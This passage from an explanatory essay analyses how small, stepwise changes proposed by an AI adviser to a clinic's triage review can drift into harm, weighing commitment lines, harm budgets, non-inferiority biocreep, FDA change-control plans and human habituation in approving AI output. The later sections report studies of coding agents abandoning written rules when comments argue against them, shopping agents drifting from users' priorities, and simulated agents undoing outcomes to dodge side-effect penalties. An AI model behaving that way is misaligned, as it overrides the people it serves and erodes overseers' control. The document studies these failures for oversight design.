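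Rizzo and Whitman also argue that vague terms make slippery slopes more likely. A promise of "adequate review" would be easy to stretch. Even "75 per cent" is vague until the staff decide whether a two-second glance counts as a review.

### When to refuse the first step

Suppose that any change in the staff's standard would be pure drift, so that the initial formula still measures the result correctly. Refusing the first change is then worth 0, stopping at setting 5 is worth 2.5, and judging each change alone leads to −20. A line that is certain to hold is clearly best. Now suppose that it holds with probability q, and that if it fails, all 20 changes follow. Its expected value is

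2.5q − 20(1 − q) = 22.5q − 20.

This is positive only if q is greater than 20/22.5, or 8/9, the same threshold as for unaided resoluteness. If the line has a 90 per cent chance of holding, drawing it is worth 0.25, slightly better than refusing everything. If the chance is 80 per cent, drawing it is worth −2.

Eight in nine is a demanding standard for a line that comes under repeated pressure. If the adviser proposes setting 6 every month and the staff have a 99 per cent chance of refusing each time, the chance that they refuse twelve times in a row is 0.99¹², or about 88.6 per cent, which is just below the required 88.9 per cent.

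This is the main case for rejecting an early step that is good in itself. Rizzo and Whitman call the underlying reasoning "accepting the trade-off": if a good decision now brings a bad one later, people should weigh the two together. They also consider the objection that this treats future decision-makers as automata who can't help doing the wrong thing. Later staff may well refuse, and the calculation avoids the objection by including the probability that they will.

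The threshold depends heavily on how far the clinic slides if the line fails:

| Where the slide ends | Value there | Chance of holding needed to beat refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Setting 10 | 0 | Any chance above zero |
| Setting 12 | −2.4 | 49% |
| Setting 15 | −7.5 | 75% |
| Setting 20 | −20 | 89% |

Accepting the early changes is much safer if something would stop the slide halfway, such as a regulator who insists on review of half of all decisions.

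The calculation also assumes that a refusal at setting 0 will last. But staff have to hold that line too, because the adviser can ask again. If refusal holds with probability r and otherwise leads to all 20 changes, its value is −20(1 − r), and stopping at setting 5 is better when q is greater than 8r/9. Staff who could hold either line equally well should therefore choose setting 5.

Refusing every change makes sense only if setting 0, full review, is much easier to hold than a later setting. It might be, because full review is the most conspicuous line and the people defending it still hold the standard that justifies it. Staff who have got used to setting 5 dislike setting 0 as much as setting 20. A contract that the clinic signs before the first change can offset this second advantage, because it doesn't depend on what staff at setting 5 want.

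Staff can also give up a little value for a firmer line. Stopping at setting 4 loses a tenth of a unit, but its 80 per cent review might be easier to defend than 75 per cent if, say, other clinics already use it. Because a line that fails could lead to a slide to setting 20, raising the chance that the line holds by half a percentage point would make up for that loss.

### When the new standard might be right

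So far the staff at setting 0 have been right about everything. Suppose instead that there is a probability p that their standard would change because they had learned something, and that in this case each of the 20 changes really is worth 0.9. With no commitment, they accept all 20. If they have learned, this is worth 20 × 0.9 = 18, and if they have drifted, it is worth −20. The expected value is

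18p − 20(1 − p) = 38p − 20.

With a firm line at setting 5, they accept five changes, worth 5 × 0.9 = 4.5 if they have learned and 2.5 if they have drifted. The expected value is

4.5p + 2.5(1 − p) = 2.5 + 2p.

The two are equal when 36p = 22.5, so that p = 0.625.

| Chance that the change is learning | No commitment | Firm line at setting 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | −20 | 2.5 |
| 25% | −10.5 | 3 |
| 50% | −1 | 3.5 |
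| 62.5% | 3.75 | 3.75 |
| 75% | 8.5 | 4 |
| 100% | 18 | 4.5 |

The line is better even if the staff think they are slightly more likely to learn than to drift, because keeping the line forgoes 18 − 4.5 = 13.5 units if they learn, while having no line loses 2.5 + 20 = 22.5 units if they drift.

A foregone gain of 13.5 units is still large, but it depends on the assumption that learning would justify all 20 changes. If the only learning came from the audit that halves the estimate of harm, staff who had learned from it would stop at setting 10, worth 10 − 100/20 = 5. The line would still give them 5 − 25/20 = 3.75, so it would be better than no commitment until p reached about 0.95. People who expect modest discoveries should therefore hold their lines more firmly than people who think they may be wrong about nearly everything.

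The possibility of learning also weakens the case for refusing the first change. Suppose again that the line may fail, that a failure leads to all 20 changes, and that it is equally likely to fail whether the staff have learned or drifted. Drawing the line then beats refusal if

q > (20 − 38p)/(22.5 − 36p),

as long as p is below 20/38, or about 0.53. Above that, even having no line beats refusal. At p = 0 the formula gives the familiar 8/9. At p = 0.25 the line needs a 78 per cent chance of holding, and at p = 0.5 only 22 per cent. To justify refusing the first change, then, the staff have to distrust both their willpower and their future judgement.

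### Freedom up to a limit

Economists have studied the same conflict in decisions about saving. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006), in *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, model a person who expects to be tempted to overspend but also expects to learn how much she really needs to spend. Before the event, she wants to maximise the average of

θU(c) + W(s),

where c is spending now, s is savings, U and W are the benefits of each, and θ is how urgent her present needs turn out to be. When the time comes, she maximises

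θU(c) + βW(s)

instead. If β is less than one, she gives her savings too little weight. Nobody else can observe θ, so she can't simply write a contract that lets her spend more when she needs to.

She should fix her spending in advance if she has nothing to learn, and leave herself free if she faces no temptation. When she has something to learn and also faces temptation, Amador and colleagues show that, under a fairly mild condition on how θ varies, it is best to set a minimum level of savings and leave her completely free above it.

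The limit follows from a simple observation. A tempted person with need θ behaves like an untempted one with need θ/β. Suppose true needs are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and β is 0.8, so that every need feels 25 per cent greater than it is. Someone who acts as if her need were 1.6 must be partly tempted, because no true need is that great. The best limit is stricter still. It falls where the felt need equals the average true need of everyone the limit would stop:

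θ/0.8 = (θ + 1.5)/2, which gives θ = 1.

People with a true need of up to 1 may spend as they like. Everyone with a greater need gets the same amount, which is right for a need of 1.25, the average in that group. Those with a need of 1.5 get too little, because the limit that restrains the others also applies to them. When temptation is weaker, the limit should be looser. If β is 0.9, for example, it affects only people with a need above about 1.23.

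The clinic's stopping line likewise allows freedom up to a point and none beyond it. The model also suggests that staff who expect to drift further should draw the line earlier. It assumes that they can estimate both their bias and the range of needs they might face, which is hard when they haven't seen the adviser's later proposals.

Amador and colleagues also note that the conflict would disappear if an outsider could verify the need. An outside doctor can verify the clinic's need by counting missed strokes, whereas nobody can verify how badly a saver wants a holiday. The staff could therefore let the line move only when the count meets a target they set in advance.

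They cannot write a target for everything, though. Halac and Yared apply the same approach to governments inclined to overspend, and point out that fiscal rules can't cover every shock, so some discretion may be best. Their model allows for shocks that persist from one period to the next, as a shortage of nurses would at the clinic.

### Steps that cannot be undone

Some of the adviser's proposals will be harder to reverse than others. If the clinic dismisses its experienced triage nurses, for example, it may not be able to rehire them. Arrow and Fisher, in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), and Claude Henry, in the same year, showed that the prospect of learning more is a reason to be cautious about hard-to-reverse steps.

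Graham-Tomasi (1985), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Irreversible Investments*, explains the argument with a piece of wild land that its owner could develop now or later, but could never restore. In the next period, he will learn how much the land is worth wild. If he ignores the fact that he will learn this, he might develop now because the expected benefits are positive. If he takes it into account, he should develop now only if the immediate gain exceeds the expected loss in the cases where he would later want to undo the development.

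In a clinic version, dismissing the nurses saves one unit this year. An audit will then show whether doing without them is worth 2 units next year, which has a 70 per cent chance, or −4 units. If the clinic acts now, it can expect

1 + 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units.

If it waits and dismisses them only after good news, it can expect 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 units. So waiting is better, even though acting now looks worthwhile on average. This year's saving would have to exceed 0.3 × 4 = 1.2 units to justify acting now.

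The argument doesn't support refusing every step. It doesn't apply if the clinic can easily reverse the change or would learn nothing useful by waiting. Graham-Tomasi also shows that when an owner can develop land gradually, the prospect of learning is a reason to develop less at first, but not necessarily to develop nothing. The clinic could try the new system at one site and keep its nurses at the others.

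This argument is also in tension with precommitment. Keeping options open is valuable because later decision-makers will know more, but that helps only if they use their knowledge well. Staff who have drifted by the time the audit arrives may dismiss the nurses whatever it finds. But drawing an irrevocable line is itself an irreversible step. The staff should therefore avoid irreversible changes as long as they trust their future judgement, and bind themselves only where they have a specific reason to distrust it.

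### Checking for attachment to the present

A person who refuses the first change may have weighed all this, or may just dislike change. *The Reversal Test* (Bostrom and Ord, 2006) defines status quo bias as an inappropriate preference for an option because it preserves the present state of affairs. In one study it describes, researchers offered two groups of Californian electricity customers six combinations of price and reliability. In the group with very reliable power, 60.2 per cent chose the service they already had, and only 5.7 per cent chose the other group's cheaper, less reliable service. Customers in the other group were almost as likely to keep their own service, and only 5.8 per cent wanted the more reliable one.

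The reversal test is a check for this bias. Someone who thinks it would be bad either to increase or to reduce something should explain why the present amount happens to be about right. In *Reversal test*'s example, people who oppose a longer human lifespan should either welcome a shorter one or explain what is special about the current length. Few points on a long scale can be better than those on both sides, so it would be a coincidence if the present one were.

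At the clinic, someone could ask staff who refuse setting 1 whether they would like a second nurse to check every decision, at a cost of another million dollars a year. If they say no, they need a reason why checking every decision exactly once is best. Their formula doesn't provide one, because the first change is worth 0.9 under it, but the risk of sliding does. They can argue, "We would gain from this change, but we don't expect to stop at setting 5." That argument passes the test if the staff can support it with an estimate of q. Bostrom and Ord accept that people can often meet the challenge.

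The bias can also contribute to drift. Each group of electricity customers preferred what it was used to, and the clinic's staff, as they drift, likewise reject any return to an earlier setting. So the test is as useful when later staff defend light review as when early staff defend full review.

### Lines that expire and lines with a price

A sunset clause, which ends an arrangement on a fixed date unless people renew it, is one option between an unbreakable line and no line. Its effects differ greatly depending on what it ends.

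If each change expires, the clinic goes back to fuller review unless staff vote to keep the new setting. Utah's 12-month agreement on AI prescribing works roughly like this. Expiry forces people to look again, which helps if they had overlooked some harm. But it does little against drift, because staff used to setting 5 value setting 0 at −7.5 and will vote to renew.

If the line expires, the staff stay at setting 5 for, say, three years and then decide whether to go on. This limits the harm from a line that turns out to be too strict. By the earlier calculation, if lifting the line would lead to all 15 remaining changes, they should lift it only if the chance that they have learned is above 62.5 per cent. If they initially put that chance at 30 per cent, they would need evidence about four times as likely to appear if they had learned as if they had drifted. Their own comfort with lighter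 review isn't evidence of this kind, because it would appear in both cases.

The other middle course is to penalize departures from the line but still allow them. Some pension schemes, for example, charge a penalty for withdrawals. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes one that also requires a month's notice before savers can stop contributing. A well-chosen penalty can discourage people selectively, because those with good reasons to leave may accept it when others won't.

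Suppose the clinic must give up $3 million a year if it goes past setting 5. Staff who have merely got used to setting 5 like setting 10 best, and by their new standard the move is worth 5 − 25/10 = 2.5 units, so they won't pay. Staff who have learned that every change is worth 0.9 expect to gain 15 × 0.9 = 13.5 units from the remaining changes, so they will. The clinic ends up with 2.5 units in the first case and 18 − 3 = 15 in the second, for an expected value of

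2.5(1 − p) + 15p = 2.5 + 12.5p.

That is better than the firm line whenever there is any chance of learning, and better than no commitment until p reaches about 0.88.

The penalty does this even though the $3 million is a pure loss when the clinic pays it. Economists call such losses "money-burning". Amador and colleagues concluded that the best arrangement never needs them when a person has only two possible levels of need. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on "Commitment vs. Flexibility"*, corrected this by showing that money-burning can be part of the best arrangement even then.

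A price for leaving a commitment works only if people whose values have drifted want to leave less strongly than people who have learned something. Staff whose drift had convinced them that every further change was worth 0.9 would pay the $3 million just as readily as staff who had learned. The clinic could raise the price above 13.5 units, but then nobody would pay it, and the line would be as rigid as one that can't be broken.

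## Approval rules that compare every proposal with the starting point

A stopping line blocks every change beyond it, good or bad. The clinic's staff could instead consider all 20 changes and use a better test for each. The obvious test is to compare every proposal with full review, the clinic's starting point, so that staff can see how far a series of small steps has moved the clinic.

### What to hold fixed

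Such a test can hold two things fixed: the state that staff compare each proposal with (the baseline) and the standard they use to compare them.

If staff get used to whatever setting they have, fixing only the baseline does not prevent drift. For example, staff at setting 10 who compare setting 11 with the starting point, setting 0, value setting 11 at 0.9 and setting 0 at −20, so they accept the change.

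| What stays fixed | How staff judge the next setting | Where they stop | Value by the initial standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | By their present standard, against the last setting | 20 | −20 |
| The baseline | By their present standard, against setting 0 | 20 | −20 |
| The standard | By the initial standard, against the last setting | 5 | 2.5 |
| Both | By the initial standard, against setting 0 | 10 | 0 |

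In the last row, staff accept any setting that is no worse than setting 0. This keeps them from ending up below where they started, but it lets them lose all their gains along the way. The standard therefore has to stay fixed to prevent drift, and comparing each proposal with the previous setting works better than comparing it with the first.

### Small losses that add up

The most recent setting is a poor baseline if staff tolerate small losses, and they usually have to. Suppose the clinic catches 95 per cent of emergencies at the start. It would need an enormous number of patients to show that a change does no harm at all, so it accepts any change that lowers that share by at most one percentage point. After 20 changes, the share could be as low as 75 per cent if staff compare each change with the one before, but no lower than 94 per cent if they compare each change with the start. The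 tolerance is the same in both cases, so the difference comes only from the choice of baseline.

Medical researchers call this problem *biocreep*. A non-inferiority trial tests whether a new treatment is not much worse than an existing one, which may be good enough if the new one is easier to take or has fewer side effects. Biocreep happens when a slightly worse treatment passes and becomes the comparison for the next trial, where a treatment that is slightly worse still can pass. *Non-efficacy benefits and non-inferiority margins* warns of it in trials that test new coronary stents and heart valves only against the previous generation.

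Gladstone and Vach (2014), in *Choice of Non-Inferiority (NI) Margins Does Not Protect against Degradation*, examined the margins in 174 trials. They assumed that 69 per cent of new treatments are worse than the existing ones. On that assumption, a treatment that passed the median trial still had a 56 per cent chance of being worse. If only half of new treatments are worse, the average chance falls to 36 per cent.

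However, approving one slightly worse option does not necessarily lead to a long decline. Everson-Stewart and Emerson (2010), in *Bio-Creep in Non-Inferiority Clinical Trials*, simulated series of 11 trials in which a new drug had to keep at least half the effect of the drug it was tested against. When each drug worked equally well in every trial, at most 6 per cent of the series led to approval of an ineffective drug, and larger trials cut this to 1 per cent. But when the share of patients who respond to such drugs fell steadily from 95 to 45 per cent, the maximum rose to 16.3 per cent, and larger trials reduced it only to 10.2 per cent. So the main danger was a comparison drug that had become less effective since researchers measured it.

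One remedy is to tie the margin to the original trials against a placebo, as *A victim of its own progress* recommends for migraine drugs. Another is to test all the options at once. *The DURATIONS randomised trial design* does this for treatments of different lengths, so that researchers don't shorten treatment step by step.

### Six rules for approving software updates

Developers can update software much faster than drug companies can test new drugs, which gives biocreep more chances to occur. Feng, Emerson and Simon (2019), in *Approval policies for modifications to Machine Learning-Based Software as a Medical Device*, simulated six rules for automatically approving new versions of diagnostic software. They judged versions by sensitivity, the share of ill patients the software flags, and specificity, the share of healthy patients it clears. A new version could acceptably replace an old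 one if neither measure fell by more than five points and at least one rose.

One rule was to approve nothing, and another was to approve everything. Two others compared each new version with either the first version or the last approved one. The two strictest rules required a new version to be acceptable compared with every version approved so far.

The strict rules also limited errors due to luck. Any test has some chance of passing a bad version, and these chances add up over many tests. One rule therefore started with an allowance of 0.2 expected bad approvals. Each test used part of the allowance, and that part became available again once the test was more than 15 rounds old. Under the other rule, the allowance also grew whenever a version proved better than the previous benchmark.

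Feng and colleagues ran each simulation 50 times. The four main ones were:

- **Slow decline.** Each new version loses 2.5 points on one number and gains 1.25 on the other, and the next version does the reverse. Every version is acceptable compared with the last, but two changes together lower both numbers by 1.25 points.
- **Rise and swings.** Versions improve for 15 rounds, then alternate between ten rounds of getting worse and ten of getting better.
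- **More data.** The developer retrains the same model on a growing set of patients.
- **Large gains.** Each proposal is four points better on both numbers than the version in use.

The average sensitivity of the version in use at the end was as follows:

| Rule | Slow decline | Rise and swings | More data | Large gains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approve nothing | 78.8% | 69.7% | 57.4% | 68.2% |
| Approve everything | No better than guessing | 71.1% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
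| Compare with the first version | 77.9% | 74.9% | 95.8% | 80.3% |
| Compare with the last version | 71.5% | 80.1% | 95.6% | 80.2% |
| Compare with all, fixed allowance | 77.8% | 79.9% | 95.2% | 80.1% |
| Compare with all, growing allowance | 77.7% | 79.9% | 95.4% | 80.2% |

Comparing each proposal with the last version failed in the slow decline. Comparing it with the first version failed in the swings because, once the software was much better than the first version, the rule allowed it to get much worse again. The clinic ended at setting 10 for the same reason. Comparing each proposal with every approved version avoided both failures, because those versions include the best so far as well as the first.

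The drawback of the strict rules was delay. With large gains, sensitivity averaged over the whole run was 79.0 per cent when the rule approved everything, 77.1 when it compared each proposal with the last version, and 75.3 under the strict rule with a fixed allowance. Approving nothing gave 68.2. The strict rule therefore lowered sensitivity by a few points temporarily, while refusing every update lowered it much more and permanently. This is good evidence that a better test can replace outright refusal, at least where overseers can measure what they care about.

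The rules also depend on being able to learn from past measurements. In a fifth simulation, the versions' performance rose and fell over time, so a version that was worse on average sometimes looked better. The strict rule with a fixed allowance ended with a sensitivity of 63.3 per cent, compared with 77.3 per cent for approving nothing. A follow-up paper, *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020), confirms that the earlier guarantees hold only if the data come from the same distribution throughout.

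### Change control plans in the United States

American law lets medical device makers get a series of changes approved in advance. Under a December 2022 statute, listed on GovInfo as *Predetermined change control plans for devices*, a maker with an approved plan doesn't have to apply again for each change consistent with it. The FDA, which regulates medical devices, gives its current guidance for AI devices in the August 2025 version of *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan*. It asks for a description of the planned changes, the methods for developing and testing them, and an assessment of their impact.

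The December 2024 version of the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* recommends that makers test each modified device against both the original and the last modified version, and describe the cumulative impact of all the changes. Makers should not introduce a change that fails its test unless they can resolve the problem. A significant change outside the plan will probably need a new application.

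The guidance is not binding, but the statute sets one baseline. Many devices reach the American market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. According to the text on GovInfo, makers may compare a new device only with the version of the older one that the FDA cleared or approved before any changes under the plan. This prevents a company from comparing its product with a device that has changed several times without a new review.

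The baseline can still move, because once the FDA clears the updated device in a new application, that version can serve as the comparison for later ones. The FDA wants a summary of the changes made under the plan but does not intend to review again whether they were adequate. So losses could still build up from one clearance to the next, though more slowly than if every update reset the baseline.

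### When the world changes by itself

A comparison with the past can also make the adviser look responsible for changes it didn't cause. If the clinic misses more strokes this year than last, the reason may be that its patients are older.

Researchers who try to stop AI agents from causing needless damage have to make a similar choice. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give an agent a reward for its task minus a penalty for changing its surroundings:

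reward − β × (distance between the actual state and a baseline state),

where β sets the weight of the penalty. They compare three baselines in small simulated worlds.

The *starting-state* baseline is the world as it was when the agent began. In a simulated sushi restaurant, a belt carries a dish towards a hungry customer. The agent is penalised if the customer eats the dish, because that would irreversibly change the world from its starting state. The agent therefore takes the dish off the belt, even though the customer was going to eat it anyway. At the clinic, an adviser with this penalty might obstruct useful changes that the staff make on their own.

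The *inaction* baseline is the world as it would now be if the agent had never done anything. This solves the sushi problem, because the customer would have eaten the dish anyway. But it fails when an agent earns a reward for rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a departure from the baseline. To undo that departure, the agent puts the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward.

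The *stepwise inaction* baseline is the world as it would be if the agent had skipped only its last action. The agent is then penalized once for each effect and has no reason to undo it. A simple version of this baseline misses delayed harm. When an agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still whole, and by the time it breaks, the breakage is part of the baseline. Krakovna and colleagues fix this by also comparing what would happen later in each case if the agent did nothing more. That version avoided the bad behaviour in both the sushi and vase worlds, but it still depends on what "doing nothing" means. If an agent driving on a winding road does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent isn't penalized for spilling coffee in the car.

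For the clinic, the inaction baseline is the most useful of the three. Nurses could fully review a random sample of this year's cases, as they did at setting 0, to show how full review performs with today's patients. The vase problem shouldn't arise if staff count only losses, not improvements, against the adviser.

The stepwise baseline resembles comparing each proposal with the last setting. It is safer for an agent than for a committee, because the agent's score adds up the penalties from all its steps. A committee that accepts any change below a certain limit ignores earlier losses unless it keeps a running total.

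### A cumulative budget

A rule with such a total could work like this:

1. Before the first change, choose which harms to measure and set a budget for each.
2. For each proposal, estimate the extra harm it would do, using the high end of the plausible range.
3. Refuse the proposal if this would take the total for any harm over its budget.
4. Otherwise, accept it if it also seems to be an improvement, and add its harm to the total.
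5. Once the change is in place, measure the harm and correct the total.

Later gains don't restore the budget unless an independent test confirms them, since otherwise the clinic could again lose everything it had gained.

Suppose the clinic allows 2.5 units of harm from triage errors. By its initial formula, the first five changes do 0.1, 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 and 0.9 units of harm, which uses up the allowance exactly. The sixth would add 1.1, so the staff refuse it. They can apply the rule even if they have come to like light review, because they only have to count errors and add up the harm.

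A stopping line at setting 5 would give the same result if the formula is right. The budget does better if the formula turns out to be wrong and the staff measure the harm accurately:

| Actual harm | Where the budget stops | Value with the budget | Value with a line at 5 | Best possible value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half as much as assumed | Setting 7 | 4.55 | 3.75 | 5 |
| As assumed | Setting 5 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
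| Twice as much as assumed | Setting 3 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |

The foregone gain is at most 0.45 units in these cases, and nobody has to decide whether the staff have drifted or learned.

The budget's main weakness is that it covers only the harms on the list. An adviser that looks for changes with little measured harm will tend to find ones that cause unmeasured harm, such as nurses losing the skill to run triage without it. Measuring lost options as well would partly address this. Krakovna and colleagues use relative reachability, which is the average reduction, across all possible states, in how easily an agent could reach each state compared with the baseline. A clinic that could no longer go back to full review would score badly on this measure. Computing it exactly takes too much computation outside very simple worlds, but staff could at least ask, for each proposal, which earlier settings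 they could still return to and how quickly.

Budgets can also block good changes. If every estimate includes half a point for uncertainty and the staff can't measure precisely enough to correct it, six harmless changes will use up a budget of three points. Feng and colleagues describe a similar problem with an error allowance that is never replenished. Eventually the rule can approve hardly anything. Their growing allowance helps, but they had to choose carefully what would increase it. If every approval did, a developer could increase the allowance by alternating between two versions that were acceptable replacements for each other. The allowance therefore grows only when a version proves better than the previous benchmark.

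The third weakness is that baselines become outdated. As new treatments arrive and patients change, there may come a time when nobody can say how the original system would have performed.

### When to renew the baseline, and who should do it

Renewing the baseline too readily brings biocreep back. If the clinic has a budget of three points and renews it six times, it can lose 21 points in all. A spent budget is therefore a reason for a review, but neither that nor the staff's comfort with the current setting is enough to justify a new budget.

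Renewing the baseline makes sense when the old one no longer allows a fair comparison, for example because the clinic now treats different conditions. Regular reviews also make sense. Feng and colleagues say that their two strict rules can't control errors indefinitely without a large loss in performance. They suggest that a partly automated approach may be the answer. For example, human experts could carry out a full analysis every couple of years, and a rule could approve changes in between.

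The reviewers should come from outside the clinic, since its staff may have drifted, and the adviser should not choose the reviewers or the date. *Understanding AI risks from its characteristics and NMPA regulation perspectives* describes a similar division of labour in China. When new training data change a device's software, the regulator has to review the update if performance differs significantly from the last registered version. Otherwise, the maker can handle it alone.

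Reviewers also need to decide how much of the past loss to count against the limit on total loss. Suppose the clinic now catches 92 per cent of emergencies instead of 95. If full review of a sample of this year's cases also catches only 92 per cent, the patients have become harder to diagnose, and the reviewers can make 92 the new starting point and count losses from zero again. If full review still catches 95 per cent, the changes caused the three-point drop, and it should still count against the limit.

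## Whether the adviser or its overseers should hold the rule

A stopping line or a harm budget works only if somebody applies it when the next attractive proposal arrives. The clinic's staff could do this, but by then they may have got used to lighter review. The adviser could do it by proposing nothing past the line, but it may misjudge what the staff care about, or somebody may talk it out of the rule. Both could hold the rule, so that a change goes ahead only if neither objects. The choice depends partly on how well people and AI systems keep to a rule over many steps, which researchers have only partly tested.

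### Experiments on gradual misconduct

The experiments closest to the clinic's problem are also the least trustworthy. In *When misconduct goes unnoticed*, Gino and Bazerman (2009) asked people to approve or reject estimates of the money in jars that each held about $10 in pennies. To approve an estimate, participants signed a statement that they believed it was within 10 per cent of the truth. In most versions they earned 4 per cent of any estimate they approved, so approving higher estimates paid more. In these versions a computer also checked one approval in ten, and participants lost $5 if the estimate failed the check.

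One group saw ten accurate estimates and then a jump to $14. The other group saw estimates that rose by about 40 cents a round and reached $14 in round 11. From then on, both groups saw the same inflated figures.

| Study | Approved after a gradual rise | Approved after a jump |
|---|---|---|
| 1: approvers gain from high estimates (76 people) | 52% | 24% |
| 2: the same, followed by a guessing task (74 people) | 43% | 12% |
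| 3: approvers gain from high estimates | 56% | 32% |
| 3: approvers get a fixed fee (148 people in both versions) | 31% | 16% |
| 4: approvers earn $1 for each correct decision (65 people) | 19% | 3% |

In the second study, participants then made their own estimates. Those who had seen the gradual rise guessed $11.14 on average, and the others guessed $10.23. If the data are sound, the gradual rise slightly raised people's own estimates, and they had approved figures well above those estimates.

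But Bazerman no longer stands by the paper. In February 2025 he wrote on Many Co-Authors, a site where Gino's co-authors report the source of the data in their joint papers, that he had taken part in a direct replication of a representative study, which did not confirm the original results. He also reported that Gino was involved in collecting the data for all four studies and that he never had the raw data. The percentages in the table are therefore poor evidence that overseers overlook gradual decline.

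Research is mixed on whether people's own small misdeeds lead to larger ones. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Slippery-Slope Effect* describes work by Welsh and colleagues, who argue that people justify small misdeeds more easily and so slide into large ones. But *The Road to Bribery and Corruption* reports four experiments in which people were more likely to commit severe corruption when the chance came abruptly than after they had committed minor forms. Neither project studied people who approve someone else's proposals, so they show at most that small steps do not always make people go further.

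### People who approve one AI suggestion after another

Better evidence about approval comes from people's reviews of code written by AI agents. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 such reviews over seven months. Between the first and second halves of each person's reviews, the overall approval rate rose from 30.1 to 36.8 per cent, and the share of reviews that asked for changes fell from 11.2 to 5.6 per cent. Reviewers also left 22 per cent fewer comments on specific lines of code in their last tenth of reviews than in their first.

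The reviewers had not become more lenient in general, since approval of code written by human programmers fell in the same projects. Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely explanation, because reviewers who approved more also commented less. But they didn't measure the code's quality, and better code would also get more approvals and fewer comments. They also looked at each code change separately, so the results don't show whether a long run of approvals left any project in a state its owners would have rejected.

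Experience can also change how people watch. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often. In interviews for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), people described adjusting their checks to the stakes and the time they had, which is often sensible. Some accounts also suggested that people's attention could lapse without their noticing, so staff who feel they are still checking carefully may be wrong.

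*Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) found that scientists' ratings of AI-generated research ideas shifted over time. To test whether repeating the survey could explain this, the researchers had 24 other people rate the same seven ideas twice. The average rating rose by 0.13 points, which could easily be chance, but the group was too small to rule out a rise of half a point.

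Having to justify decisions in writing can make people more careful about accepting AI suggestions. Tao, Meyer and Kizilcec (2026), in *Think Before You Accept*, asked students to write a short data analysis proposal, then gave them eight AI suggestions for improving it, four of them deliberately flawed. Among the 129 students in the main comparison, those who only had to accept or reject each suggestion accepted 65 per cent of the flawed ones, while those who also had to justify each decision in writing accepted 41 per cent. The students who wrote justifications accepted sound suggestions at least as often as the others.

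Many of the students' justifications were superficial, and they gave them only once. By the twentieth proposal, staff might be writing stock answers. Staff whose standard has drifted could also sincerely justify every step, so the clinic should also ask them to justify the total change. At the sixth proposal, they would have to explain why 70 per cent review is better than 100, as well as why it is better than 75.

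*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) suggests watching for warning signs, such as reviews getting shorter while the approval rate stays the same, as well as rotating people between tasks and sharing long tasks among several overseers. Rotation should reduce fatigue, but it helps against drift only if the new people have a different idea of what is normal. The clinic could therefore bring in nurses who have just spent a month doing full reviews.

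### How well AI systems keep to a rule

An adviser can abandon a rule even though it doesn't get tired. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three AI models 12 coding tasks in a row and a written rule to follow throughout. One rule put speed ahead of repeated security checks. In some runs, comments in the code argued against the rule. The order of the tasks was random, so a rise in violations could not be explained by harder tasks at the end.

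When the comments appealed to security, GPT-5 mini went from never breaking the speed rule to breaking it in every run by step nine. The other two models, Haiku 4.5 and Grok Code Fast 1, rarely broke that rule. The models mostly followed rules that favoured security when the comments appealed to convenience. But under pressure, Grok Code Fast 1 sometimes broke a rule that protected privacy.

These models seem to abandon a rule more readily when the argument against it appeals to something they value strongly. That is a problem for a stopping line at the clinic, because the argument for crossing it would also appeal to good values. For example, the clinic's files might include a note that another million dollars would pay for treatment patients are waiting for.

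The experiment used small models from 2025, small programs, and rules with only two choices. The models also wrote code instead of advising anyone, so the results don't show how often a current adviser would drop a limit over months of proposals.

AI shopping agents can also replace a user's priorities with their own. *CAVEAT* (Li, Epperson and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in simulated online shops. Agents bought the best product for the user 78.6 per cent of the time in neutral shops, but only 17.3 per cent when the shops used sponsored listings, delayed charges and similar tactics.

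In a separate test, Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.6 Sol to buy a product with two qualities, such as a light and long-lasting laptop, without saying which mattered more. They changed only the order in which the request named the qualities. Of the products it had looked at, the model bought the one that was best on the first-named quality in 45 of 50 runs with one order and 41 of 50 with the other. They call this objective drift. It suggests that a clinic that asks for "savings and safety" might get different advice from one that asks for "safety and savings". Unlike value drift, it happened within a single errand, so the test doesn't show that priorities move further with each step.

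More capable models and more reasoning helped, as did having the agent settle what the user wanted before browsing and check its decision before buying. On the hardest tasks, this procedure raised GPT-5.6 Sol's success rate from zero to 80 per cent. An adviser could similarly write down the staff's standard before the first proposal and check each later one against it.

### Circular preferences in AI models

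An adviser with circular preferences could lead the clinic through a series of changes and back to where it started, without anyone's values changing. In 2024, Lucassen, Henry and colleagues looked for such preferences by asking two models to choose between pairs of cards from the game Dominion (*Evaluating Stability of Unreflective Alignment*). GPT-4's choices contained far fewer cycles than the older GPT-3.5-turbo's. When the researchers showed the models a cycle and asked whether to keep or remove it, GPT-4, unlike GPT-3.5-turbo, always chose to remove it.

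Lucassen and colleagues also warned that if capable models tend to discard preferences that don't survive reflection, they might discard a safety rule that fits badly with their other goals. Their experiment involved only stated choices about cards, so it is weak evidence about such rules.

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) later found the same trend in many more models. In *Utility Engineering*, they asked 23 models to choose between pairs drawn from 500 outcomes, such as getting a pet parrot. They then checked how often a model's preferences among three randomly chosen outcomes ran in a circle. In the largest models, this happened less than 1 per cent of the time.

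A low rate of cycles among random triples does not rule out one long cycle. Suppose someone prefers the higher setting in every pair on a dial with n settings, except that they prefer the lowest setting to the highest. A triple then forms a cycle only if it includes both ends, so the share of triples that do is

(n − 2) ÷ [n(n − 1)(n − 2)/6] = 6/[n(n − 1)].

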